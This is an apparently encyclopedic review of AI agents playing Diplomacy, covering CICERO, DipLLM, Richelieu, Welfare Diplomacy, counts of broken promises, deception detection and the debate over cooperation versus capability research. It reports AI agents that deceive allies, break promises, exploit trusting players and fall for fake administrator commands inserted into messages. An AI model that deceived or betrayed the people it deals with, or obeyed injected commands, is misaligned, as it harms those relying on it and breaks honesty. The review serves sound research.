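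An average over all messages also counts a trivial promise as much as one that decides the game, so it could hide a pattern like that of DeepMind's Learned Deviator, which cheated only when it had most to gain. The records of the 2024 games include the messages and orders needed to count how often CICERO kept promises when breaking them would have helped it, but Wongkamjan and colleagues did not report such a count.

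## 2023 to 2026: general language models as Diplomacy players

Meta built CICERO using data from human games and a planner made for Diplomacy. By 2023, researchers could describe the rules and the board to a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and have it negotiate and write orders. They could also easily change the rules, swap one model for another or replay a single turn many times. This made it easier to study whether talk helps players, whether they keep their promises and whether others can spot false ones. But the new agents played against other programs, which limits what researchers can conclude about people from the results.

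### How well the new agents play

A language model that has to write all its orders at once plays very badly. In *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), one such model played against six copies of DipNet, the imitation agent from 2019, and scored 0.2 per cent, compared with an equal share of 14.3 per cent. The paper's own agent chooses an order for one unit at a time, and the prompt for each unit lists the orders already chosen for the others. This change alone raised the score to 9.9 per cent, and further training on Diplomacy positions raised it to 29.4 per cent.

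The team created the training examples by letting DipNet play and using piKL to calculate better moves, with DipNet as the anchor policy. DipLLM therefore still depends on the human games that DipNet imitated. In no-press games against a mixed group of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent and CICERO 20.8. Neither used search in these games, so CICERO played without its planner. In a separate test, one DipLLM won more than an equal share of games against six CICEROs that did use search. Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of CICERO's training data, but they estimated the amount of CICERO's data from its use of computer chips. Since the agents sent no messages, these results concern only tactics.

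*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent of the same name that can also negotiate. Each turn, a general language model judges which players are friends or enemies, sets a short-term goal, looks up similar positions from earlier games, negotiates and then chooses orders. The agent collects those earlier games by playing against copies of itself. The prompts instruct the model to consider whether the other player is lying, and whether to deceive that player in return, before it writes a message. Unlike CICERO, Richelieu also keeps a score of each player's honesty by comparing what they say with what they do.

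Guan and colleagues ran full-press games in which Richelieu controlled three or four powers and CICERO the rest, with a separate copy for each power:

| | Richelieu: won | CICERO: won | Richelieu: led a draw | CICERO: led a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Richelieus, three CICEROs** | 6.83% | 6.03% | 8.63% | 6.90% |
| **Three Richelieus, four CICEROs** | 6.70% | 6.10% | 8.30% | 7.03% |

These percentages are for each copy. Guan and colleagues report no margins of error, but they typically played 1,000 games. If they did so here, Richelieu's lead in outright wins is only about one standard error in each row and could be luck. The lead is more convincing when draws count too, with a copy of Richelieu finishing first in about 15 per cent of games and a copy of CICERO in about 13 per cent. Richelieu was probably a little stronger under these conditions.

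### A scoring rule that lets everyone gain

Standard Diplomacy always has losers, which limits how much it can show about cooperation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes three rules to remove this limit. After each winter, players receive Welfare Points equal to their supply centers minus their units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if someone holds 18 centers. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and nobody wins or loses.

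A player with five centers therefore earns nothing that year if it has five units, and five points if it has none. One player can gain without another losing, because if the players divide the 34 centers peacefully in the first year and then disband all their units, six of them can earn five points a year and the seventh four.

A player without units cannot defend its centers. Suppose everyone has disbanded and four winters remain. Germany, with five centers, can expect 4 × 5 = 20 points if it keeps the peace. If it instead builds three units, takes three undefended centers in each of the next two years, and then disbands again, it earns 2 points in the first winter, 5 in the second, and 11 in each of the last two, for a total of 29. Germany's neighbors therefore need either a reason to trust it or a way to make the attack unprofitable.

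Mukobi and colleagues prove that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Under the peace agreement, each player takes one unowned center, disbands its units in an agreed year and helps punish anyone who attacks. Disbanding earlier gives everyone more points but works only if the players can organize a punishment. The agreement fails if they disband exactly two years before the end, because an attacker has time to profit and the others have too little time to retaliate.

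In another simplified version, two players border the same unowned center, and a stable, peaceful agreement could give it to either of them. Each prefers the agreement that gives it the center, but both may lose out if they cannot agree. This version tests negotiation more directly than standard Diplomacy does, because the players can do badly as a group.

### Peaceful agents that anyone could exploit

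Mukobi and colleagues had language models play ten-year games of Welfare Diplomacy with three rounds of messages per turn. They ran five games for each model, with the same model playing all seven powers. They measured the outcome with

root Nash welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

where u is each player's points per year. The measure rewards equality, since a single player with nothing brings it down to zero. Under the best peaceful division it is (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.8.

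GPT-4 did best. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 also did better than an agent that moved at random, but several other models did not. GPT-4's agents took the unowned centers, soon began to disband units and rarely tried to enter occupied regions. In standard Diplomacy, agents built in almost the same way took centers from each other much more often. The scoring rule evidently affected how peacefully the models behaved.

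The team then replaced one player with an exploiter. It followed GPT-4's policy until three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units in total. It then switched to FPPI-2, DeepMind's no-press agent, and started taking centers. Once it held more than ten centers, or two years remained, it went back to GPT-4's policy and disbanded units to collect points.

A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models disbanded units next to aggressive neighbors, failed to defend against obvious attacks and did not organize countermeasures. Mukobi and colleagues call the models "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept attributing peaceful motives to an exploiter long after it began attacking.

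The agents had done well together because they trusted everyone. That included players who did not deserve it, which is one way to fail the test of trust. Unlike DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, they also did nothing to deter cheating. The evidence covers only models from 2023 and one game for each choice of exploiter, so it is weak evidence of how later models would respond.

### Whether talk helped

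In Welfare Diplomacy, having more rounds of messages was associated with higher welfare. Without messages, the models were about as good at writing valid orders and taking unowned centers, so the gain probably did not come from more competent play. This is better evidence of useful communication than a higher score in standard Diplomacy would be, because the measure counts everyone's welfare. But the result comes from copies of the same model, which may understand each other unusually well.

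Negotiation seems to have helped Richelieu less than planning did. Guan and colleagues added its parts one at a time and tested three copies against four CICEROs. Setting short-term goals raised the win rate from 0.7 to 3.3 per cent. Adding the steps for reasoning about negotiation raised it only to 3.8 per cent, though it also reduced the share of games Richelieu lost outright from 65.3 to 57.3 per cent. This comparison measures the benefit of thinking carefully about what to say, which may differ from the benefit of being able to talk at all.

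In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) directly compared full-press and no-press games. They built software that lets almost any language model play without special training. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and gives each model a private diary and a record of its relationships. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from Mistral. Games had three rounds of negotiation per turn and ended by the game year 1925. The score rewarded surviving, holding supply centers and winning early.

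OpenAI's o3 came first, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came second. In games with messages, o3 led by 0.65 points, a lead well within the range of chance, but it led by a statistically significant 3.1 points in games without them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships limited its score in games with messages because it was reluctant to attack its allies.

The figures do not establish this. The two leads differ by about 2.5 points, and the published significance levels imply a standard error of roughly 2.7 for that difference, so the effect of talk on o3's lead could easily be zero. If the claim were true, it would be interesting because it would mean that talk had created obligations that affected the model's moves.

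### Counting promises

Unlike the 2024 study of CICERO, Duffy and colleagues published the share of promises that each model broke. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out promises from the messages, and another checked them against the next set of orders. If a message contained several promises, the program counted only the one it was most confident about. The researchers did this for eight games with each of four models:

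| Share of promises broken | Not to interfere | To keep the peace or defend | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| **Qwen3** | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| **Mistral-Small** | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks more often, but that explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48 per cent.

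These rates cannot be compared with CICERO's, though they look far worse, because CICERO's is a share of all its messages, not of its promises. There is also no human rate for comparison, because Duffy and colleagues did not apply their method to human games.

Duffy and colleagues call the broken promises betrayals and see a sense of strategy in them, since the models mostly break promises that would limit what they can do. A simpler explanation may be that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by leaving its units where they are, and with basic prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time. A promise of support requires an order that names the exact move, and Duffy and colleagues report that the models often got these orders wrong. Their program counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it cannot distinguish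 a model that chose to abandon an ally from one that tried to help but wrote an impossible order.

The ally loses the battle in either case, so the rates are still a concern for anyone relying on these models, but they are weak evidence of deception. The program's judgments were also only moderately consistent. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed 84 per cent of the time on 50 test messages, a score of 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

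A model's behavior also depends heavily on its instructions. As Duffy and colleagues made their prompts more aggressive, the share of hold orders from Mistral-Small fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. With the most aggressive prompts, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. A model that rarely breaks promises under one set of instructions may therefore break them more often under another.

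### What games between models can show

None of these new agents played against people, so none of the results shows a language model matching CICERO's performance in its league. CICERO's planner assumes that other players behave roughly like people, so its predictions may be worse against language models. Richelieu could therefore have gained its small lead over CICERO without being any better at winning over a human ally. As with the two DORA agents, success among one group of programs may not carry over to other partners.

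The same problem affects tests of how well an agent understands other players. Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu identified relationships correctly about 86 per cent of the time and other players' intentions about 75 per cent of the time. But every player in these games was a Richelieu agent, four using GPT-4 and three using Meta's Llama 3. The test needed players that recorded their own goals, and these players reasoned in the same steps as the agent trying to understand them.

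Models can also respond to tricks that would be unlikely to work on a person. In another experiment by Duffy and colleagues, Turkey had to improve its relations with six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and fake administrator's commands inserted into the message worked 31 per cent of the time. Sincere apologies did much better than appeals to reason or fairness. The researchers counted a success when a power changed its recorded attitude from "enemy" to something friendlier, whether or not it then stopped attacking, so the experiment shows that Mistral-Small was easy to manipulate but not that apologizing is good diplomacy.

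Games between programs are still useful for finding weaknesses. If a simple program can exploit GPT-4's agents, a competent person who noticed the same weakness probably could too. Good results are harder to interpret because they may depend on partners that are unusually predictable or trusting. *Welfare Diplomacy* has the further problem that no group of experienced human players exists for it. Much of the research, even on games between programs, has concentrated on who wins. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticizes this focus and instead compares the tactics that people and models use in their messages.

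### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

In *Should I Trust You?*, several of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments use part of CICERO to help a player judge whether the sender of an offer will keep to it. Their program first works out which orders the sender asks the recipient to give and which the sender promises in return. CICERO then supplies the orders the recipient might otherwise have given and those the sender might give after breaking the promise. Its value network estimates how each combination would turn out for both players.

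In the Burgundy example, England promises to support a French attack. The following invented numbers give the expected scores for France and England, in per cent:

| | England supports the attack | England moves to Brest |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks Burgundy** | France 18, England 18 | France 12, England 23 |
| **France covers Brest** | France 15, England 16 | France 15, England 16 |

The program calculates three differences from such estimates:

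- The bait is what France would gain by accepting an honest offer: 18 − 15 = 3.
- The switch is what France would lose if it accepted and England broke its word: 18 − 12 = 6.
- The edge is what England would gain from France's acceptance if it planned to break its word anyway: 23 − 16 = 7.

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive, believing it is dangerous, and faking it would benefit England. But an honest England could make the same offer with the same three numbers, because they measure the incentive to lie, not whether England is lying. The program therefore combines them with a numerical representation of the message's wording, and a small neural network trained on messages that players had labeled determines whether to flag the message.

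The researchers tested the program on 1,000 messages from human games, of which 80 were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies, so a player had good reason to take its warnings seriously. But it missed the other 61 lies, so a player could not assume that an unflagged message was honest. In 41 of the missed lies, there were no proposed orders for the program to analyze. Correcting its reading of the other 20 by hand raised the share of lies it caught only from 24 to 30 per cent.

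For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to judge the same messages. It flagged 45.5 per cent of them and caught 55.1 per cent of the lies, only slightly better than the 45.5 per cent it would have caught by flagging the same number at random. The researchers conclude that current language models do not seem able to recognize deception, but a test of one small model cannot support such a broad claim.

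The program did worse on messages from Meta's collection of games, some of which included CICERO. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7 per cent of its warnings. They compared promises with final orders, so they checked for broken commitments rather than lies. Nobody has yet reported using the program in live games, where players might ignore its warnings or become too suspicious of honest allies.

In its one false alarm in the first test, Germany warned Russia that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, suggested a move and promised not to interfere with it. Germany kept the promise even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it, which is the behavior that the test of commitment is meant to measure. Researchers could use the switch and edge values to find the turns on which a player had most to gain from betrayal, then count how often that player kept its promises. That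 would supply the figure missing from the 2024 study of CICERO.

### Persuasion in 2026

In the 2024 games, CICERO persuaded people about half as often as other people did. Newer models do much better in a different setting, text conversations about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the minds of members of the British public. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation (median length 14 minutes), and then rated their agreement again.

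The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

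The AI systems seem to have won largely by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then made an AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its advantage disappeared against debaters who had meanwhile practiced with it and studied its replies (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

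More information would help much less in Diplomacy. Someone deciding about a policy may change their mind after learning a relevant fact, and whether they can rely on the persuader tomorrow matters little. France can already see every unit on the board. It needs to know whether England will give the promised support, and 240 extra words from England cannot prove that. Diplomacy players also expect lies, have their own interests to protect and hear from rival persuaders. Experienced players know their subject well, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

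CICERO's language model learned to write short messages like those of human players, whereas the 2026 study used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The newer models might well explain a joint attack more clearly than CICERO could and get more people to agree to it. But this, their main advantage, would be awkward to use in a blitz game, where players have no time to read long replies.

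## Cooperation research or capability work: the arguments since 2022

Meta described CICERO as a step towards machines that cooperate with people. Its critics considered it capability work, meaning research that mainly makes AI systems more capable, whatever people use them for. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but apply different criteria. Some judge CICERO by Meta's aims, and others by what it maximized during play. Other possible criteria are where its methods were later used and what safety researchers learned from it.

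Dafoe and colleagues defined "Cooperative AI" as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a precise definition because they worried that the term would otherwise be confused with trustworthy AI, beneficial AI and similar ideas. The definition does not settle the dispute over CICERO, since a project can have this aim and still produce an agent that improves only its own position.

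### What Meta was aiming for

Meta AI wrote that it was releasing CICERO's code to encourage progress in human-AI cooperation, and that Diplomacy could be a "safe sandbox" for studying how people and machines interact. It also acknowledged that how to make language models follow particular intentions reliably and how to decide what those intentions should be were open problems.

Noam Brown, one of CICERO's designers, gave a fuller account on the podcast No Priors while still at Meta. When he was looking for a new project in 2019, people suggested games such as Hanabi, Werewolf and Settlers of Catan. Programs had just beaten experts at StarCraft II and Dota 2, and Brown thought five people could crack a game like Catan within a year. He wanted a problem that would require new techniques, so the team looked for the hardest game it could think of. He added that AI systems have to understand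 how to cooperate with people to be useful outside games.

In this account, difficulty was the first reason for choosing Diplomacy, as it would be for a capability researcher. Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together, would have been a more obviously cooperative choice. But Dafoe and colleagues had argued that researchers also needed mixed-motive games, because problems of trust and commitment don't arise when everyone wants the same thing. Choosing Diplomacy over Hanabi is therefore consistent with either cooperation research or capability work.

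Critics on internet forums about AI risk objected to the word "cooperation", pointing out that Diplomacy also rewards manipulation and betrayal, which Meta's publicity had left out. Some compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. One reader found it depressing that Meta was proud of a system that talked to people mainly to form alliances against other people. Others replied that CICERO could do nothing outside one board game and that its messages were tame.

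The critics were right that Meta's publicity was selective, but Meta did disclose some of what worried them. It wrote in the headline of its announcement that CICERO "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people", and the supplement to the scientific article included a warning that similar methods could help someone manipulate others. Meta said much less about broken promises.

CICERO counts as cooperation research by its stated aim. But that aim is weak evidence, because a company interested only in capabilities would have had the same reasons to describe its work this way.

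### What CICERO maximized

The seven players' combined score in Diplomacy is fixed, and CICERO chose its orders to increase its own expected share, so at first sight it could not contribute to research on joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues also wrote that the new field would "point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas", where people acting in their own interests leave everyone worse off.

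Whether CICERO counts as cooperation research depends on whose welfare one considers. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish a social planner, who wants a whole population to do well, from an individual who cooperates to achieve its own goals. A planner responsible for all seven players has nothing to improve in standard Diplomacy, but an individual player still has to find partners, agree on a plan and decide whom to trust.

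A short calculation shows how much room the fixed total leaves for shared interests. Suppose that every player's score varies by the same amount from game to game, with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two players' scores is ρ. Since the total never varies, its variance is zero:

7σ² + 42ρσ² = 0

The 42 counts each of the 21 pairs of players twice. The equation gives ρ = −1/6, compared with −1 for a two-player game. A typical pair in Diplomacy is therefore only weakly opposed, and the scores of two close allies can rise and fall together. But the average is fixed at −1/6, so if some pairs become more aligned, others must become more opposed.

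Supporters can also argue that rivalry is a good way to learn cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues describe competition between groups as one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill in both biological evolution and human history, and suggest that strong competition of this kind may be a useful way to train machines to cooperate. They also note that work on games of pure conflict can produce methods useful elsewhere. For example, researchers developed counterfactual regret minimization for poker and later used it in games with mixed motives.

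These arguments justify using Diplomacy to learn skills, but the skills must then transfer to situations in which everyone can gain. CICERO would not transfer easily. Its value network predicts shares of a fixed total, so it would need retraining even for Welfare Diplomacy, which uses the same map but lets all players do well together. Its language model also learned from people who were playing for a share of that fixed total.

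### The agenda's warnings about cooperative skill

Before CICERO's critics objected that allies gain at other people's expense, Dafoe and colleagues had raised the same concern in a section on the possible harms of their own field. Several of the warnings in that section describe Diplomacy quite well.

One warning is that cooperation can harm the people it excludes. Criminals cooperate through reputation systems on hidden markets, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep prices low. Cooperation can also undermine competition that benefits everyone else, as when students share answers in an exam. Dafoe and colleagues mention research suggesting that pricing software may increase the risk of collusion between firms even if the firms never communicate. In these examples, the harm to outsiders may be larger or smaller than the partners' gain, whereas in Diplomacy the two are always equal.

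Another warning is that skills useful for cooperation are often useful for coercion. An agent that communicates with people whose interests partly conflict with its own has to learn to send messages they accept as honest and to recognize when they are lying. These abilities would also help a swindler. A filter like CICERO's, which discards messages that would hurt the sender's prospects, could help someone run a fraud as well as arrange a joint attack.

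The ability to make commitments can also serve both purposes, because it makes threats as well as promises credible. CICERO could not bind itself to keep a promise of support or to take revenge.

However, coercion is not always a reason to object. Dafoe and colleagues point out that punishment often sustains cooperation, and that people who sign a legal contract agree in advance to a penalty for breaking it. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents made agreements reliable in this way. A critic therefore has to show that a new ability would do more harm than good, which depends on who gets it and what they can do with it.

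Dafoe and colleagues propose a general answer, which they call the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". It holds that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually make people better off overall. Standard Diplomacy cannot test this hypothesis, because none of the arguments for it applies there:

- Those who cooperate gain directly, and their gains may outweigh the losses of people they exclude. In Diplomacy, the gains and losses cancel exactly.
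- When everyone becomes better at coercion, the effects tend to cancel out, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. In Diplomacy, seven better negotiators would still average a seventh of the points each.
- Historically, large cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones. In Diplomacy, an alliance that keeps growing eventually has nobody left to take centers from except its own members.

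The agenda contains one argument in CICERO's favor. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some abilities help cooperation more than coercion, and suggest that cheap talk may be one, because listeners can ignore messages that don't benefit them. Apart from its moves on the board, CICERO could only send other players messages. But the argument holds only if listeners can find out whether listening benefits them. Players in Meta's anonymous league had little chance to learn this, while those in the 2024 games at least knew that bots were present.

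### Where the method went

Critics worried about capabilities will want to know whether CICERO made other AI systems more powerful. The clearest documented case involves its planning algorithm, piKL, which *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used to help language models answer questions. Meta also lists two of the paper's four researchers, Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, as contributors to CICERO.

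Jacob and colleagues began with the problem that a language model can give inconsistent answers. It may answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, but answer "no" when asked whether "Chicago" is correct. They turned this into a game between two players that use the same language model. The generator receives a random instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players get a point if the guess is right.

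The generator and discriminator could score perfectly with an absurd code in which the generator answers "Nairobi" when it should be correct and "Honolulu" when it should be incorrect, and the discriminator reads the answers that way. DORA had the same problem with its private conventions. piKL handles it as it did in Diplomacy, except that the anchor here comes from the language model instead of from human games.

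Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator originally gives "Honolulu" a probability of 0.4 and "Chicago" 0.6 when it should be correct. The discriminator judges the two answers correct with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The generator receives the instruction to be correct only half the time, so the values of the two answers are 0.4 and 0.15. If the discriminator's judgments stay fixed and λ = 0.1, the new weights are

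Honolulu: 0.4 × e^(0.4/0.1) ≈ 21.8

Chicago: 0.6 × e^(0.15/0.1) ≈ 2.7

The generator now chooses "Honolulu" about 89 per cent of the time. In the full procedure the discriminator also adjusts, and the two players repeat this for 5,000 rounds. The language model itself needs no further training.

With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed models with 65 billion and 540 billion on several tests. That is a gain in capability, though some of the tests measured truthfulness, which safety researchers also want. The method has little to do with cooperation between parties whose interests differ, because both players always have the same goal.

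Even this influence comes mainly from the earlier no-press research. Jacob and colleagues take piKL from the work that introduced it, so they would have had the algorithm even if Meta had never added conversation. They cite CICERO as a system that used a similar method to choose actions rather than messages.

### From poker to reasoning models

Brown later moved to OpenAI and worked on reasoning models, which use extra computing time before they answer. He traces that idea to poker, although CICERO also planned before it wrote its messages.

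In 2015 he was part of a group at Carnegie Mellon University whose poker program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. On No Priors, he said that the program had trained for about two months but played instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. He later calculated that letting the program plan during a hand would improve it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. He had made it about 100 times larger in three years of doctoral research.

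In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) tells the story the same way. He goes from poker to Go and then to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and the text of his slides mentions neither Diplomacy nor CICERO. CICERO also worked differently from o1. Its planner was separate from its language model, whereas a reasoning model works through a problem in the text it generates.

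Brown has also changed his mind about one of the main ideas behind CICERO, explicitly predicting what each other player will do. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says he used to think an agent obviously needed explicit models of other people, but now thinks sufficiently capable language models learn to understand others without a separate component. He describes OpenAI's multi-agent work as very different from earlier approaches, many of which he thinks rely too much on hand-made rules.

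He did keep the warning about self-play. In the interview he says that self-play can produce strange behavior outside two-player zero-sum games, as Meta's researchers found with DORA. The Diplomacy work may have influenced his later thinking on this point, although he illustrates it with chess, Go and poker.

It is easier to trace CICERO's researchers into later capability work than to trace its ideas. Stanford NLP Group (2025) describes Brown as an OpenAI researcher who specializes in reasoning, self-play and multi-agent AI, and who co-developed CICERO. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* names him, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu as the team behind a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wei is probably the Alexander Wei on Meta's list of contributors. Working on CICERO may therefore have helped train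 people who later did important capability work. But their careers don't show that the mathematics model used anything from CICERO, and Brown already had the idea of planning from poker.

CICERO's code was used mostly in outsiders' research on Diplomacy, including the work on broken promises and suspicious offers. Meta said it had no plans of its own to use the research. CICERO also seems to have improved at least one person's play. Brown told Latent Space that he did not use it when he won the 2025 World Diplomacy Championship, but that watching its unusual moves had helped him.

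The documented effect on general AI capabilities is therefore small. Within a few years, general language models could negotiate in Diplomacy without CICERO's hand-built planner and filters, and Brown says in the same interview that the quality of its language model held the project back. A critic could still plausibly argue that a successful demonstration encourages other laboratories to try similar things, but CICERO's influence would be hard to separate from that of the much larger successes of language models that began at about the same time.

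### What safety researchers gained

Brown told Latent Space that many safety researchers liked CICERO, and that several had contacted him because they thought its design might be a good way to make AI systems safe. Each message had an intent behind it, so the designers could see what the message was supposed to convey. Brown named none of these researchers and had an obvious interest in a favorable account, but the advantage is real, since investigators have no such record for most language models.

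Some forum readers were less reassured by the same design, arguing that honesty is a property of a whole system and that honest parts can combine into a system that misleads people. CICERO fits this description, and someone who checked its language model and planner separately might find nothing wrong with either.

Researchers learned more from testing CICERO than from its design. Park and colleagues' criticism and the 2024 count of broken commitments both depended on its transcripts and code. CICERO also became a common example in writing about AI deception, though some writers wrongly claimed that its training had rewarded deceit.

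Meta deserves some credit for these findings because it released the code and let researchers apply for access to the data, but outsiders tested its claim about honesty. The evidence on deception was a by-product of the project, and almost none of it would exist if Meta had pursued the same goals but kept its code and transcripts private.

Most of these tests did not require such a strong player, as Duffy and colleagues showed by counting the promises that ordinary language models broke. Researchers could have used a weaker program that recorded its plans to show how replanning leads an agent to break a promise it made sincerely.

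Testing whether an agent can win while usually telling the truth about its plans required a strong player. A weak agent may keep its promises only because it fails to notice when betrayal would help it, so its honesty would be poor evidence of how a more capable agent would behave. But CICERO's strength also made some results harder to interpret, such as the distrust shown by people who kept losing to it in 2024.

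Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that what scientists learn justifies the danger they create. CICERO was a fairly safe experiment by that standard, since it could not pursue a plan outside Diplomacy. The same limitation makes what researchers learned from it less valuable, because much of its behavior came from a planner and filters that newer systems lack.

### How others have classed it

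Later descriptions of CICERO differ mainly in what they measure. The table gives some of the main verdicts and the criterion behind each:

| Verdict | Source | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **A breakthrough for cooperative AI** | Yann LeCun of Meta, 2022 | Its aim and its ability to work with people |
| **An expert liar** | Park and colleagues, 2023 | The false beliefs it caused in other players |
| **Short of the promise of cooperative AI** | *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024 | Its skill at persuasion and deception |
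| **A controllable system that safety researchers welcomed** | Noam Brown in Latent Space, 2025 | The benefit of its design to safety |
| **The first AI to reach human level in Diplomacy** | Stanford NLP Group, 2025 | Its playing strength |

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* makes the strangest of these arguments. It concludes that CICERO has not reached "the full promise of communicative and cooperative AI", partly because CICERO has difficulty with deception. On this view, better lying would have brought CICERO closer to cooperative AI, which makes little sense under the 2020 definition.

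LeCun and Park et al. can both be right, because a player can work well with an ally for six turns and mislead that ally on the seventh. The separate objection about the fixed total of centers would apply even to an agent that kept every promise to its allies, because it would still be taking centers from other players.
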